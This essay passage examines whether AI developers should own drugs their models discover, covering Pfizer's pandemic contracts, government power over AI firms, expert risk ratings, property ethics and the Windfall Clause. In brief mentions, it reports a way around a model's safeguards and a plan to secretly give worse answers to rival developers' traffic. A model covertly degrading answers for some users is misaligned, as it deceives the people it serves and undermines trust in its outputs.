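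Argentina began talks with Pfizer in June 2020, and in October its Congress passed a law that let the government take on most of the legal risk. Suppliers remained liable for negligence, fraud and malicious conduct. Pfizer wanted a decree to change this. President Alberto Fernández refused, but the government agreed to take out international insurance. In late December, Pfizer asked Argentina to put up state assets as collateral, which might have included bank reserves, embassies or military bases. Argentina immediately refused, and the two sides did not reach a deal.

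Argentina could refuse because it had other suppliers. It built its vaccination programme around Russia's Sputnik V, China's Sinopharm and the AstraZeneca vaccine. But parents of teenagers with disabilities wanted Pfizer's vaccine because their children were not eligible for any other brand, according to MercoPress' *Argentina green lights arrival of US-developed vaccines* (2021). By July 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 95,000 Argentines.

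That month, Fernández changed the law. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto de Necesidad y Urgencia N° 431* (2021) removed suppliers' liability for negligence, but not for deliberate wrongdoing, and set up a public fund to compensate people harmed by a vaccine. Creditors still could not seize central bank reserves, military property or embassies. Euronews (2021) reported that Vilma Ibarra, a senior official, attributed the decree to "conversations and concessions with the laboratories". Argentina then ordered 20 million doses from Pfizer, after what the Buenos Aires Times described as months of negotiations.

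Brazil gave way faster. In January 2021 its health ministry rejected Pfizer's terms as abusive. On 10 March, Brazil enacted a law that let public authorities take on the legal risk of COVID-19 vaccines (International Bar Association's *New Brazilian legislation on civil liability for adverse Covid-19 post-vaccination events*). Five days later it signed a contract for 100 million doses that included most of the terms it had rejected.

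The US consumer group Public Citizen examined that contract and several others in *Pfizer's Power*. Brazil needs Pfizer's consent to announce or discuss the deal, or to accept Pfizer vaccines donated by another country. If Brazil accepted a donation without consent, Pfizer could cancel the contract and still demand full payment for its remaining doses.

The table adds three more countries. The details for Peru come partly from OjoPúblico's *'Bullying' Pfizer's demands include countries use sovereign assets as collateral* (2021), and those for South Africa from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pfizer backs down over “unreasonable” terms in South Africa vaccine deal* (2021).

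| Country | What it kept out of the deal | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | State assets as collateral; cover for deliberate wrongdoing | Cover for negligence; a public compensation fund |
| Brazil | Little, after first refusing | Immunity of state assets; penalties for late delivery; freedom to discuss the deal |
| South Africa | State assets as collateral | Cover for legal claims; down payments it could never recover |
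| Colombia | Nothing known | Immunity of state assets; Pfizer's right to judge whether its legal protection was adequate |
| Peru | Nothing known | Immunity of state assets; cover for side effects and late deliveries |

Giving up immunity is less drastic than pledging an embassy. If a government gives up immunity, then loses a dispute and does not pay, Pfizer can ask a court to let it collect from state property. Pfizer told the Bureau that it wanted the same legal protection it had in the United States and did not intend to touch diplomatic, military or cultural property. It defended the secrecy clauses as standard commercial practice, according to Common Dreams (2021).

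Richer buyers accepted some of these terms too. Britain agreed to settle disputes through secret arbitration, and the US government promised not to announce anything about its contract without Pfizer's consent. But Pfizer made the same promise in return, whereas Brazil's contract required only the government to stay silent. Pfizer charged poorer countries $10 to $12 a dose, compared with $19.50 in the United States, so it seems to have used its bargaining power in those countries mainly to avoid legal risk.

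Pfizer's vaccine negotiations with governments are good evidence that a company with a vital medicine can change a country's laws. They also suggest that this power tends to be narrow, because all the reported demands concerned the vaccine and none involved taxes, elections or unrelated legislation. Governments were also negotiating in an emergency, when Pfizer had about two billion doses to sell that year and a country that delayed could lose its place in the queue.

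Pfizer's strength came from its know-how and access to raw materials as well as its patents. In September 2021, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, signed a law that allowed Brazil to break vaccine patents in an emergency, but vetoed the parts that would have made patent owners share their know-how and supply raw materials (Reuters' *Brazil's Bolsonaro signs law that could break COVID-19 vaccine patents* (2021)). Without that know-how and those materials, a Brazilian factory would have struggled to copy the vaccine.

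The company that discovers a medicine may not be the one that negotiates with governments. BioNTech, a German company, developed a Covid-19 vaccine and brought in Pfizer to help test, make and sell it. Pfizer's negotiators then dealt with Latin American ministries. An AI developer that patented a molecule and licensed it to a drug maker would probably be in BioNTech's position. It could earn a great deal, but the drug maker would decide what to demand from health ministers unless the licence said otherwise.

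### Do cures buy goodwill?

AI companies may value cures for the good reputation they bring as well as the income. Many Americans object to data centres near their homes and worry about losing their jobs to AI. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* describes medicine as a way for the companies to win them over. Lloyd Price, a partner at the advisory firm Nelson Advisors, calls it "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" and thinks real medical advances could make the public see AI as an essential utility. Anthropic was also reportedly promoting health care and biology to reassure investors before it sold shares to the public.

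OpenAI has used the same promise to lobby the government. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* covers a report in which OpenAI's staff argue that AI can speed up drug discovery and find new uses for approved drugs. They call for wider access to medical and scientific data and for investment in computing, laboratories, energy and infrastructure. They also want the government to treat advanced AI as a national research resource.

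OpenAI does not have to own any drugs to ask officials for more computing and energy, which would help its whole business. It only needs officials to believe that its AI will help somebody find cures.

Owning the cures might even make a developer less popular. Americans already dislike big drug companies and blame their profits for high prices, and Axios warns that an AI company could face a similar backlash if it seemed to put profits ahead of patients. Of the two hypothetical developers with equally good models, the one that owns the patent gets both the credit for the lung cure and the blame for its price, while the one that rents its model to drug makers can take some of the credit and leave the blame to a drug maker. Anthropic's work on neglected diseases avoids much of this problem, because nobody expects those drugs to be very profitable.

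Price's comparison with a utility should also worry developers a little. Governments regulate utilities closely, and often set their prices.

### What governments can do to an owner

A patent depends on governments to enforce it, and they can override it with a compulsory licence. An owner that withholds a cure gives them a better reason to do so. Rich countries can turn against owners too. In 2021, President Biden backed a waiver of intellectual property rules, a decision that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called "so wrong".

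Drug companies have owned medicines that millions of people needed to stay alive, and none has come to rule a country. They have had real influence over drug policy, but they could not stop Congress from letting Medicare negotiate prices. If owning cures led easily to wider political power, drug companies would probably have gained it by now.

AI developers are also subject to government control. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

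Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Senior staff went to Washington to argue its case, but the models remained unavailable until 1 July.

A government would have found it harder to take a drug away from Anthropic so quickly. A compulsory licence can take more than a year to issue, and the owner is still paid. A developer that owned successful drugs would have kept collecting royalties while its models were off. That income would help it survive a dispute with the government, even if it did not help it win.

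The order also affected countries that had no part in the dispute. A hospital in Brazil or a laboratory in Germany would have lost both models because of a decision in Washington. Their governments can license a local factory to copy a patented pill, but they cannot make a company in San Francisco run a model for them. Most countries may therefore find it harder to secure access to a leading AI than to a drug.

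### If governments come to rely on the same companies

These checks may weaken as governments use more AI. Officials might hesitate to switch off a model they used to process tax returns, guard networks and advise generals. Hadshar argues that existing checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labour, where nobody can do much without persuading many others to help. A company with millions of AI workers would depend less on people's consent.

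In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, which concerns human rights in the European Union, Marciniak (2026) offers a way to judge when dependence becomes dangerous. The risk is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them properly reviewed. Marciniak does not object to companies merely because they are large.

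In 2021, Pfizer's contracts with some countries came close to meeting all of these conditions. People needed the vaccine, other suppliers had too few doses, the terms were secret, and private arbitrators would settle disputes. An ordinary patented drug is less worrying because courts can review a licence and the patent eventually expires. An AI system inside a government could meet the conditions for much longer, especially if the officials meant to check it relied on it for advice.

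Suppose a health ministry uses one developer's AI to run its hospitals, and the developer also owns a cure that the ministry can't afford. The ministry could issue a compulsory licence, but it might not dare if the developer could respond by raising the price of its AI or withdrawing it. The developer would be making this threat to protect its income from the cure, but it could make the threat only because the hospitals rely on its AI. A developer that owned no drugs could make the same threat to get a tax cut or a weaker safety law.

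The threat would not always work, because the developer would lose its fees and other customers would see how it treated governments. The ministry could also switch to a rival if it had kept its records in a form another system could read, but a provider with no close rival would be much harder to resist.

### Is the AI the real source of power?

The developer's AI seems to matter more than its discoveries in most of these cases. A developer that lost all its drug patents but kept the best model could look for new drugs the next year and go on selling AI to everyone else. If it had only the patents, its income would end when they expired.

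Controlling the AI also gives a developer powers that a patent does not. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model quietly less useful to people developing rival AI models, a change it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. Stratechery took the episode as proof that the company was able and willing to secretly alter its models to suit its policy preferences.

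An AI developer with its own drugs would have a motive to give worse answers to a customer working on the same target, and the customer might never find out. Nobody has reported a developer doing this to a drug company. Owning drugs could therefore make a developer's power over its AI more dangerous, even if ownership itself added little power.

Owning drugs is most valuable to an AI developer when it has close competitors, which is also when it is least likely to become politically dominant. If several developers have similar models, a patent can turn a brief lead into years of control over one medicine, as the bargaining example showed. But officials can then buy AI elsewhere, so it is hard for any one developer to dominate a government. A developer that pulls far ahead may be able to do so, but by then it has little need of patents.

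The argument is weaker for discoveries other than drugs. A developer that secretly worked out how to build much better chips, weapons or robots could use them to extend its lead, and controlling those discoveries might matter as much as controlling the AI that made them.

### Could concentrated ownership make AI safer?

80,000 Hours sets out, without endorsing, the case some people make for having fewer companies control powerful AI. A developer with no competitors would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety. Great powers could not go to war if one country held all the power. Terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons if only one organisation had an AI that could help them.

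Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the same risks without handing control to a few people. Competing to be the sole winner could also be dangerous, because rivals who expected to lose everything would take bigger gambles. Some measures help with both problems, such as audits for hidden loyalties in an AI system, which make it harder for either a person or an AI to seize power through it. Hadshar is unsure whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks overall.

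Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, is more firmly opposed. Konwinski's main objection, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is that a handful of companies would decide who could work on the most advanced AI and what they could study. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge each other. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons where scientists could use leading models without joining one of those companies. Whoever ran the commons would still have to decide who could use a model capable of designing a pathogen.

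None of the safety arguments requires a developer to own drugs. The argument about biological weapons supports restricting who can use a strong biology model, but a developer can do that and still let approved customers own every molecule they discover with it.

The same decision could still serve both safety and profit. A developer that kept its best biology model in-house to prevent misuse would also deny it to competing drug companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason mattered more. Stratechery makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, describing its safety policies as sincere but says they also happen to be very good for business. The safety reason would be easier to believe if an independent body decided which scientists get access.

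### How experts rate the danger

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. The experts did this over three rounds and rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

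The experts considered power centralisation one of the five most severe risks, scoring it 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 11% if both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

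A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. These outcomes are very different, and $100 billion is not an enormous loss for the world economy. The definition of power centralisation also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize control of a government. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of the experts' beliefs and warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The average of 18% has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%.

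One expert thought the risk would persist because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Owning cures would be one way to capture those benefits. But the study had no questions about patents or drugs, and its definition focuses on people who own or have access to powerful AI systems. The five-year period also leaves little time for AI-discovered drugs to matter, since even rentosertib is still in phase 3.

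## Moral claims to the gains from discoveries

The law mostly lets the owner of a cure decide whether to share it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) ask who ought to benefit, starting with two inventions whose owners made different choices.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for delivering babies in difficult births. Until then, doctors might break the mother's pubic bone or perform a caesarean section, which was often fatal. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and hid them under drapes while using them. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published details of a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice.

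Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent without paying royalties. The belt halved the rate of injury in car accidents, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The forceps are a better argument against secrecy than against patents, because a modern patent would have required the Chamberlens to publish their design, and anyone could have copied it after 20 years. Volvo gave up less by sharing its seat belt patent than a drug company would. It made its money from cars and didn't have to spend $2 billion on trials before it could sell a seat belt. An AI developer that earns its money from model fees and leaves the trials to others is more like Volvo.

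### A claim for everyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. To satisfy this claim, people must actually get goods, services or money that improve their lives, not just a theoretical opportunity to benefit. These can come from a company, a government or a fund.

They call a technology "advanced" if it changes many aspects of life and could do enormous good, as electricity did and AI may. A drug for one rare disease would not qualify, so their claim applies mainly to AI itself, not to each drug that AI helps to find. But their argument from human rights can also cover a single medicine that people need to stay alive.

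They reject only the idea that an owner has a moral right to keep all the benefit. They do not say that everyone should get an equal share, and they accept that inventors and investors may deserve more than other people and should get a fair return. They leave aside, as a separate question, whether everyone should have a say in how companies or governments run the technology. Both work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns leading AI models and part of a drug business, so their conclusion applies to their own employer. They write that the views are theirs and not necessarily the company's.

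Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, starting with human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Their argument relies on a more modest idea, that people have a right to what they need for a minimally decent life, including health. If a technology is the only way or the best practical way to secure that right, people have a claim to it. In an epidemic, the claim to a life-saving drug can outweigh the owner's right to exclusive control.

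Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail to protect human rights, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help, which may well be the company that controls the treatment. This is their reply to a company that objects that protecting human rights is the job of governments. They accept that the argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met. It is therefore much stronger for the only cure for a fatal lung disease than for a slightly better psoriasis pill.

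Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Some philosophers think people must always do whatever has the best results overall, but many others find this too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need only the milder principle that people should do something extraordinarily good if it takes little sacrifice. Developers would point out that building advanced AI is expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the sacrifice is small compared with what the world could gain, but they admit that some philosophers think the size of a sacrifice matters however much good it does.

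For drugs, the cost of sharing depends on where the patients live. A company gives up almost nothing by licensing its pill to generic manufacturers for countries too poor to pay the full price, but doing the same in the United States could cost it most of its profit.

The third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. No child chooses where to be born, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider this unfair and think luckier people have a responsibility to make it less so. Technology is a good way to do that because access to inventions such as the steam engine and electricity has had a large effect on which countries became rich. Sending money might work too, but they note that rich countries are not sending enough.

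An inequality can be unfair, however, without being any particular company's job to fix. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that people give fairness a lot of weight in ordinary life. This won't persuade someone who believes that we only have to make up for harm we have caused.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared knowledge is more likely to persuade that person, because it concerns something developers took. Modern AI depends on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the current work of teachers, miners, power companies and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists share their results on the understanding that those who use shared knowledge will also add to it. They conclude that developers owe something back, and that sharing research papers may not be enough.

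The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, denies that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and each spend a day running it, providing music and stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up the day. He also thinks that nobody may throw books into your house and then demand payment. He concludes that inheriting language and institutions from earlier generations does not give people a "general floating debt" to society.

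Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do much more than overhear the music. They collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and build products from it. Unlike the people in Nozick's other example, who have books thrown into their houses, developers sought out what they use. This seems right, though it supports a debt to the people who produced the knowledge more clearly than a debt to everyone. A farmer on a remote island, for example, may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the farmer contributed.

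The fifth argument is that those who gain from the world economy share a responsibility to make it fair. Billions of people cooperate through trade under rules that international institutions enforce, and hardly anyone can opt out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a system with that much influence over people's lives has to be fair to them, and that the present one is not. About 650 million people are hungry, and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poor countries.

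Governments write trade rules, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say wealthy countries should act first to fix them. But they argue that developers also profit from the rules and can help when governments don't. This argument is stronger for drugs than for most technology. World Trade Organization rules require most member countries to grant 20-year patents on medicines, so a drug owner's power abroad comes directly from the system Gabriel and Kasirzadeh criticise.

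Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on all five arguments together, since each has gaps that others can fill. But the arguments from rights, luck and global rules share a gap. They all make developers responsible partly because governments are failing to act. If a developer paid high taxes and governments used the money to buy medicines for everyone who needed them, the developer could reasonably say it had done its part.

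### What owners can say for themselves

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of private property in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He argued that people own their labour, so when they work on something that belongs to nobody, they mix their labour with it and it becomes theirs. Someone who gathers acorns in a forest, for example, owns them. Locke added that people must leave "enough, and as good" for others and may not take more than they can use before it spoils.

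Locke counted the grass his horse had eaten and the turf his servant had cut as his own property, so he didn't require owners to do the work by hand. A developer whose AI has found a molecule could claim it on the same grounds, by comparing its model to the horse. But if a drug maker has rented the model, the model is working for the drug maker, and Locke's reasoning seems to favour the customer, as do developers' standard contracts.

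Nozick questioned how much a person can come to own by mixing their labour with something unowned. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, does the astronaut own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe? AI makes this problem more pressing because a generative model can propose millions of structures in one search. Running the software doesn't seem enough to give anyone a moral right to all of them.

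Locke's limits on property also restrict what a developer could claim. Patenting every good molecule for a target would not leave enough for others, though patenting just one would. A company that patents a promising drug and then shelves it is letting it spoil, which Locke also ruled out. India's rule that owners must work their patents reflects a similar idea.

Other philosophers think property is created by law rather than labour. An essay on the University of Oxford's politics blog describes ownership as the product of public rules, which differ between societies and periods. This view fits patents better than acorns, because patents exist only where a legislature has provided for them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that property rights restrict other people, so an owner has to explain how one person's work can impose a duty on everyone else.

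Nozick argued that someone may take something as long as others are left no worse off than if they had not taken it. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, because travellers could otherwise have drunk from it. But Nozick thought a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, because patients are no worse off than if he had never made it and other people can still buy the chemicals.

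The best moral argument for the owner of the lung cure is that the owner has not made patients worse off, since they had no cure before and now they have one at a price. This argument works just as well if a machine invented the cure. It conflicts fundamentally with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view that people can have a claim to help even from someone who has not made them worse off.

But Nozick's argument does not justify current patents. A patent also restricts people who later invent the same thing independently. Nozick accepted that this does make them worse off, and he thought they should be free to use and sell their inventions. Since people rarely try to reinvent something they already know about, he suggested limiting a patent to roughly the time it would have taken someone else to make the discovery.

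For an AI-discovered molecule, that time could be very short. The leading AI models are only months ahead of their competitors, so a rival might well have found the same molecule within a year. On Nozick's reasoning, the discoverer would then deserve a patent of about a year, not 20. But the rival would still have needed many years of trials to show that the drug worked, so his reasoning supports long protection for the company that pays for trials and much less for a developer that only proposes the molecule.

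Owners may also say they deserve a reward for their skill and the risks they took. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this up to a point. The article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects authors' interests, and people can object to undeserved bad luck without objecting to gains earned through effort. But they note that luck plays a big part in science, as when a contaminated dish led to the discovery of penicillin.

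When AI does most of the inventing, the skill belongs mainly to the people who built the model, who may never have thought about the disease. They deserve credit, but they usually earn it from every other use of the model too. The financial risk lies mostly in the trials, so the reward for risk should go mainly to whoever paid for them. A developer that paid for them has as good a claim as any drug company.

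### Would sharing mean fewer cures?

The most common moral defence of drug patents is that they help future patients. If competitors could copy a drug as soon as a company had proved that it worked, few companies would pay for trials, and people who fall ill in 20 years would have fewer treatments. High prices may hurt today's patients and still do more good than harm over time.

This argument doesn't depend on who invented the drug, so it also applies to AI-discovered drugs as long as testing them remains expensive. But it justifies only as much protection as companies need to run the trials. They currently need a lot, because even a drug that sells well takes years to repay the cost of its own trials and of the other drugs that failed. If AI made trials succeed more often, companies would need less protection, and the moral case for a 20-year patent would be much weaker.

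Prizes or promises to buy the drugs could also give companies a reason to run trials, if governments offered enough. Innovators in general seem willing to work for a small share of the value they create, about 2% by Nordhaus's estimate, though few of them face costs as high as those of drug trials.

An AI developer that wants a royalty for its model's suggestions could make a weaker version of this argument, that training a leading model is expensive and the hope of drug profits helps to raise the money. But OpenAI and Anthropic built their current models without owning an approved drug, using money from investors and income from other customers. For the argument to hold, drug profits would have to pay for something that those sources would not, such as a specialised biology model or a large laboratory.

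### Others who helped

If contributing to a discovery earns a share of the gains, others qualify besides the AI developer and the drug company. Locke pointed out that a loaf of bread takes the work of the ploughman and the baker, and also of the people who trained the oxen, mined the iron and cut the timber for the mill. He wanted to show that most of the loaf's value comes from labour, and did not suggest that the woodcutter owned part of it. The woodcutter had presumably sold the timber, but many of the people whose work goes into an AI-discovered drug have sold nothing to its owner.

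The user who posed the problem may have contributed a lot or very little. A scientist who notices that a neglected protein might cause a disease, asks a model for ways to block it and rejects the poor answers has a strong claim. Someone who types "find a drug for this disease" has only stated a goal that thousands of patients share. Standard contracts give each of them the whole output.

The people whose papers and data trained the model also have a claim, but it is hard to divide among them. A leading model depends on scientists' papers for most of its biological knowledge, yet it would be no worse without any one scientist's. It makes more sense to treat the claim as shared, and a developer could meet it by funding open research or giving universities cheap access. Patients can contribute too. Insilico's software found the target of rentosertib in tissue data from people with the lung disease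 the drug is meant to treat, so these patients may have a better claim than most to an affordable price.

Taxpayers funded much of the science behind new drugs. Americans who helped fund the research behind the cancer drug Xtandi, for example, could reasonably resent paying more for it than patients abroad. Companies pay something back through taxes and wages, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that this fairly repays everyone who contributed. Unlike their claim, the taxpayer's claim would put patients in the country that funded the research first, even if patients elsewhere needed the drug more.

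Trial volunteers risk their health, which no investor does. The patients in rentosertib's phase 2a trial took a placebo or a drug that nobody had yet shown to work. They consented, and some may have benefited, but consenting to a risk does not mean giving up any claim to the resulting gains. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, calls for plans to give participants continued access to a treatment that helps them. It would be reasonable to go further and expect a company to sell the drug at an affordable price in every country where it ran trials.

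AI strengthens the volunteers' claim relative to the other claims, because a model can do much of a chemist's work but can't yet replace the people who take an untested drug.

### Benefiting without having control

Suppose the owner of the lung cure gives it free to every patient in the world. The owner has then done all that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could ask, because everyone who needs the drug benefits from it. But patients would still depend on the owner, which could end the free supply next year or limit it to countries whose governments had been helpful to it.

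Gabriel and Kasirzadeh touch on this problem when they list non-domination among the arguments they don't develop. This is the idea that wide access to technology may stop some people from unjustly imposing their will on others. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains why domination matters even if the powerful are kind. He calls his view republican after the Roman republic, whose thinkers held that a slave with a gentle master was still a slave.

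Pettit compares three ideas of freedom. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought you are free if nothing prevents you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought freedom required every door to be open, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because if someone can close a door whenever they like, you go through it only with their permission, even if they never close it.

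The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), also by Pettit, gives the example of Britain's American colonists. The British government might have taxed them only a penny, but it had the power to take their last penny. A drug owner that charges a low price may have the same kind of power if nothing stops it from raising the price.

In a brief mention of medicine, Pettit writes that people in urgent medical need may have to depend on the "philanthropic or exploitative offers of others", which exposes them to domination, and that the law should therefore guarantee everyone basic security. He groups charity with exploitation because both leave the patient dependent on someone else's decision.

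A follower of Nozick might answer that refusing to sell a drug isn't interfering with anyone. The researcher who keeps his drug to himself takes no option away from patients, because without him they wouldn't have had the drug at all. This objection is serious when the owner relies on secrecy. It is much weaker when the owner holds a patent, because a patent holder can also go to court to stop a factory in India or Brazil from making the drug for patients who want to buy it.

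Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit says the degree depends on factors such as how long the power lasts and how much trouble or danger the powerful party would face for using it. The owner of a patent on the only cure for a disease has a lot of power over patients, but less if a government can issue a compulsory licence quickly, and none from the patent once it expires.

Pettit proposes the eyeball test for how much protection people need to be free. They have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He means the test for people within one society, but he has argued elsewhere that whole peoples should also be free from domination by one another and by international bodies. Brazil's dealings with Pfizer in 2021, when Brazil accepted most of the terms it had called abusive, would probably fail a similar test.

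Libertarians distrust this view because it gives governments so much to do. Pettit accepts interference that does not make the interferer a master, and Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness* (2010) argues that this lets officials override what people say they want in the name of their real interests. A government that seized patents to protect patients could end up dominating drug companies or the patients themselves.

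Pettit shares part of this worry. He wants courts, elections, a free press and clear laws to control the state, so that people who lose from a decision can attribute their loss to bad luck rather than to officials' hostility or indifference. Compulsory licences are already subject to some of this control, because the owner can have the decision reviewed.

A claim to benefit from a discovery and a claim to control it require different things from the owner. A donation programme helps patients but leaves the owner in control. Moderna gave up a little more control with its temporary promise not to enforce its vaccine patents, though the promise did not include the company's know-how. With a permanent licence open to any qualified manufacturer, the owner would no longer decide who could make the drug, even if patients paid slightly more than they would for a donated one.

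An AI developer could sign a windfall clause, promising to give away part of any enormous profits, and still decide by itself who may use its best model and for what. People everywhere might then become healthier and richer while depending more and more on that company's goodwill.

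## Proposals for sharing profits and shares in AI companies

Compulsory licences, patent pools and prizes each deal with particular drugs. Other proposals would share the profits or ownership of the whole AI company. Most of the money would come from selling AI, since drugs are unlikely to become a large part of a developer's income soon.

### The Windfall Clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise, made while its profits are still modest, to give away part of them if they ever become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues then worked out how it might operate.

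The clause measures a company's profit as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger it. The company gives away nothing below a threshold and a rising percentage of each slice of profit above it, as with income tax. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates to a company whose profit equals 2% of world output.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Percentage to give away | Amount owed, as a share of world output |
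|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because profit stops at 2% |

The company would owe 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of its profit. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so the company would give away about $230 billion of its $2.2 trillion profit.

Payments start once annual profit passes about $110 billion. A few of the world's most profitable companies already earn more than that, but a company with a profit of $160 billion would owe only $500 million. To owe anything, a developer that earned money only from drugs would need more than 180 of them, each making $600 million a year.

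O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the expected cost is low at the time of signing. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and the clause would then take $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Discounting the same yearly payments from 2060 onward gives closer to $1.1 billion, but a large company could afford either sum. The drug company Gilead gave away $447 million in 2015, more than any other company that year.

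US law probably allows such a promise. Directors may give company money to charity if they think it benefits the company, and courts judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options were reasonable pay for the head of a small company, and later earned Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax.

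No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

### Ways out of the clause

If a company refused to pay, the intended recipients would have to sue. A law student's analysis of English law, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that the company would usually do better by breaking its promise, because it would then have to pay only if it lost in court, and the court would be unlikely to order it to pay more than it already owed. If it owed $230 billion and had a 30% chance of losing, refusing would cost an average of $69 billion plus legal fees.

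Just before the profits arrived, the company could also sell its technology to a buyer that had not signed the agreement. English courts will not undo such a sale if the buyer acted in good faith. They might award damages, but a judge who doubted that AI would ever produce a windfall could dismiss the loss as "remote speculation".

The same analysis suggests three possible fixes. The contract could leave the size of any damages to a panel of AI experts. The recipient could give the company something in return for its promise, because English courts will not order anyone to make a promised gift. The company could also promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something that money cannot replace. The author thinks none would be foolproof and shelved the project in 2023.

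Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in 2020 in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagines lawyers drafting a clause on a budget of $10 million. A company that later made $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion looking for a loophole, a million times the drafting budget. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. Leike concludes that nobody knows whether the legal system could cope with a ratio of a million to one.

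Leike admits making up the numbers, and they are too high for the illustrative rates. At today's world output, a company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on avoiding the payment. A commenter pointed out that extra legal spending helps less and less, because a case eventually depends on the judge and the evidence. But $2 trillion would still be 200,000 times the drafting budget.

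A company can also make its profits look smaller, or move them. Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) found that when prices rose, oil, gas and mining companies shifted about 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit to subsidiaries in tax havens. AI profits may be even easier to shift, because a developer can assign a patent or a model to a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork, while an oil field has to stay where it is. A clause that counted the whole corporate group's profits would prevent this shifting, but a company could still sell the technology to outsiders, or spend so much on computers that it had little profit left to report.

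### Who would spend the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable, legitimate in the public's eyes and acceptable to developers. They leave the choice of distributor to later research.

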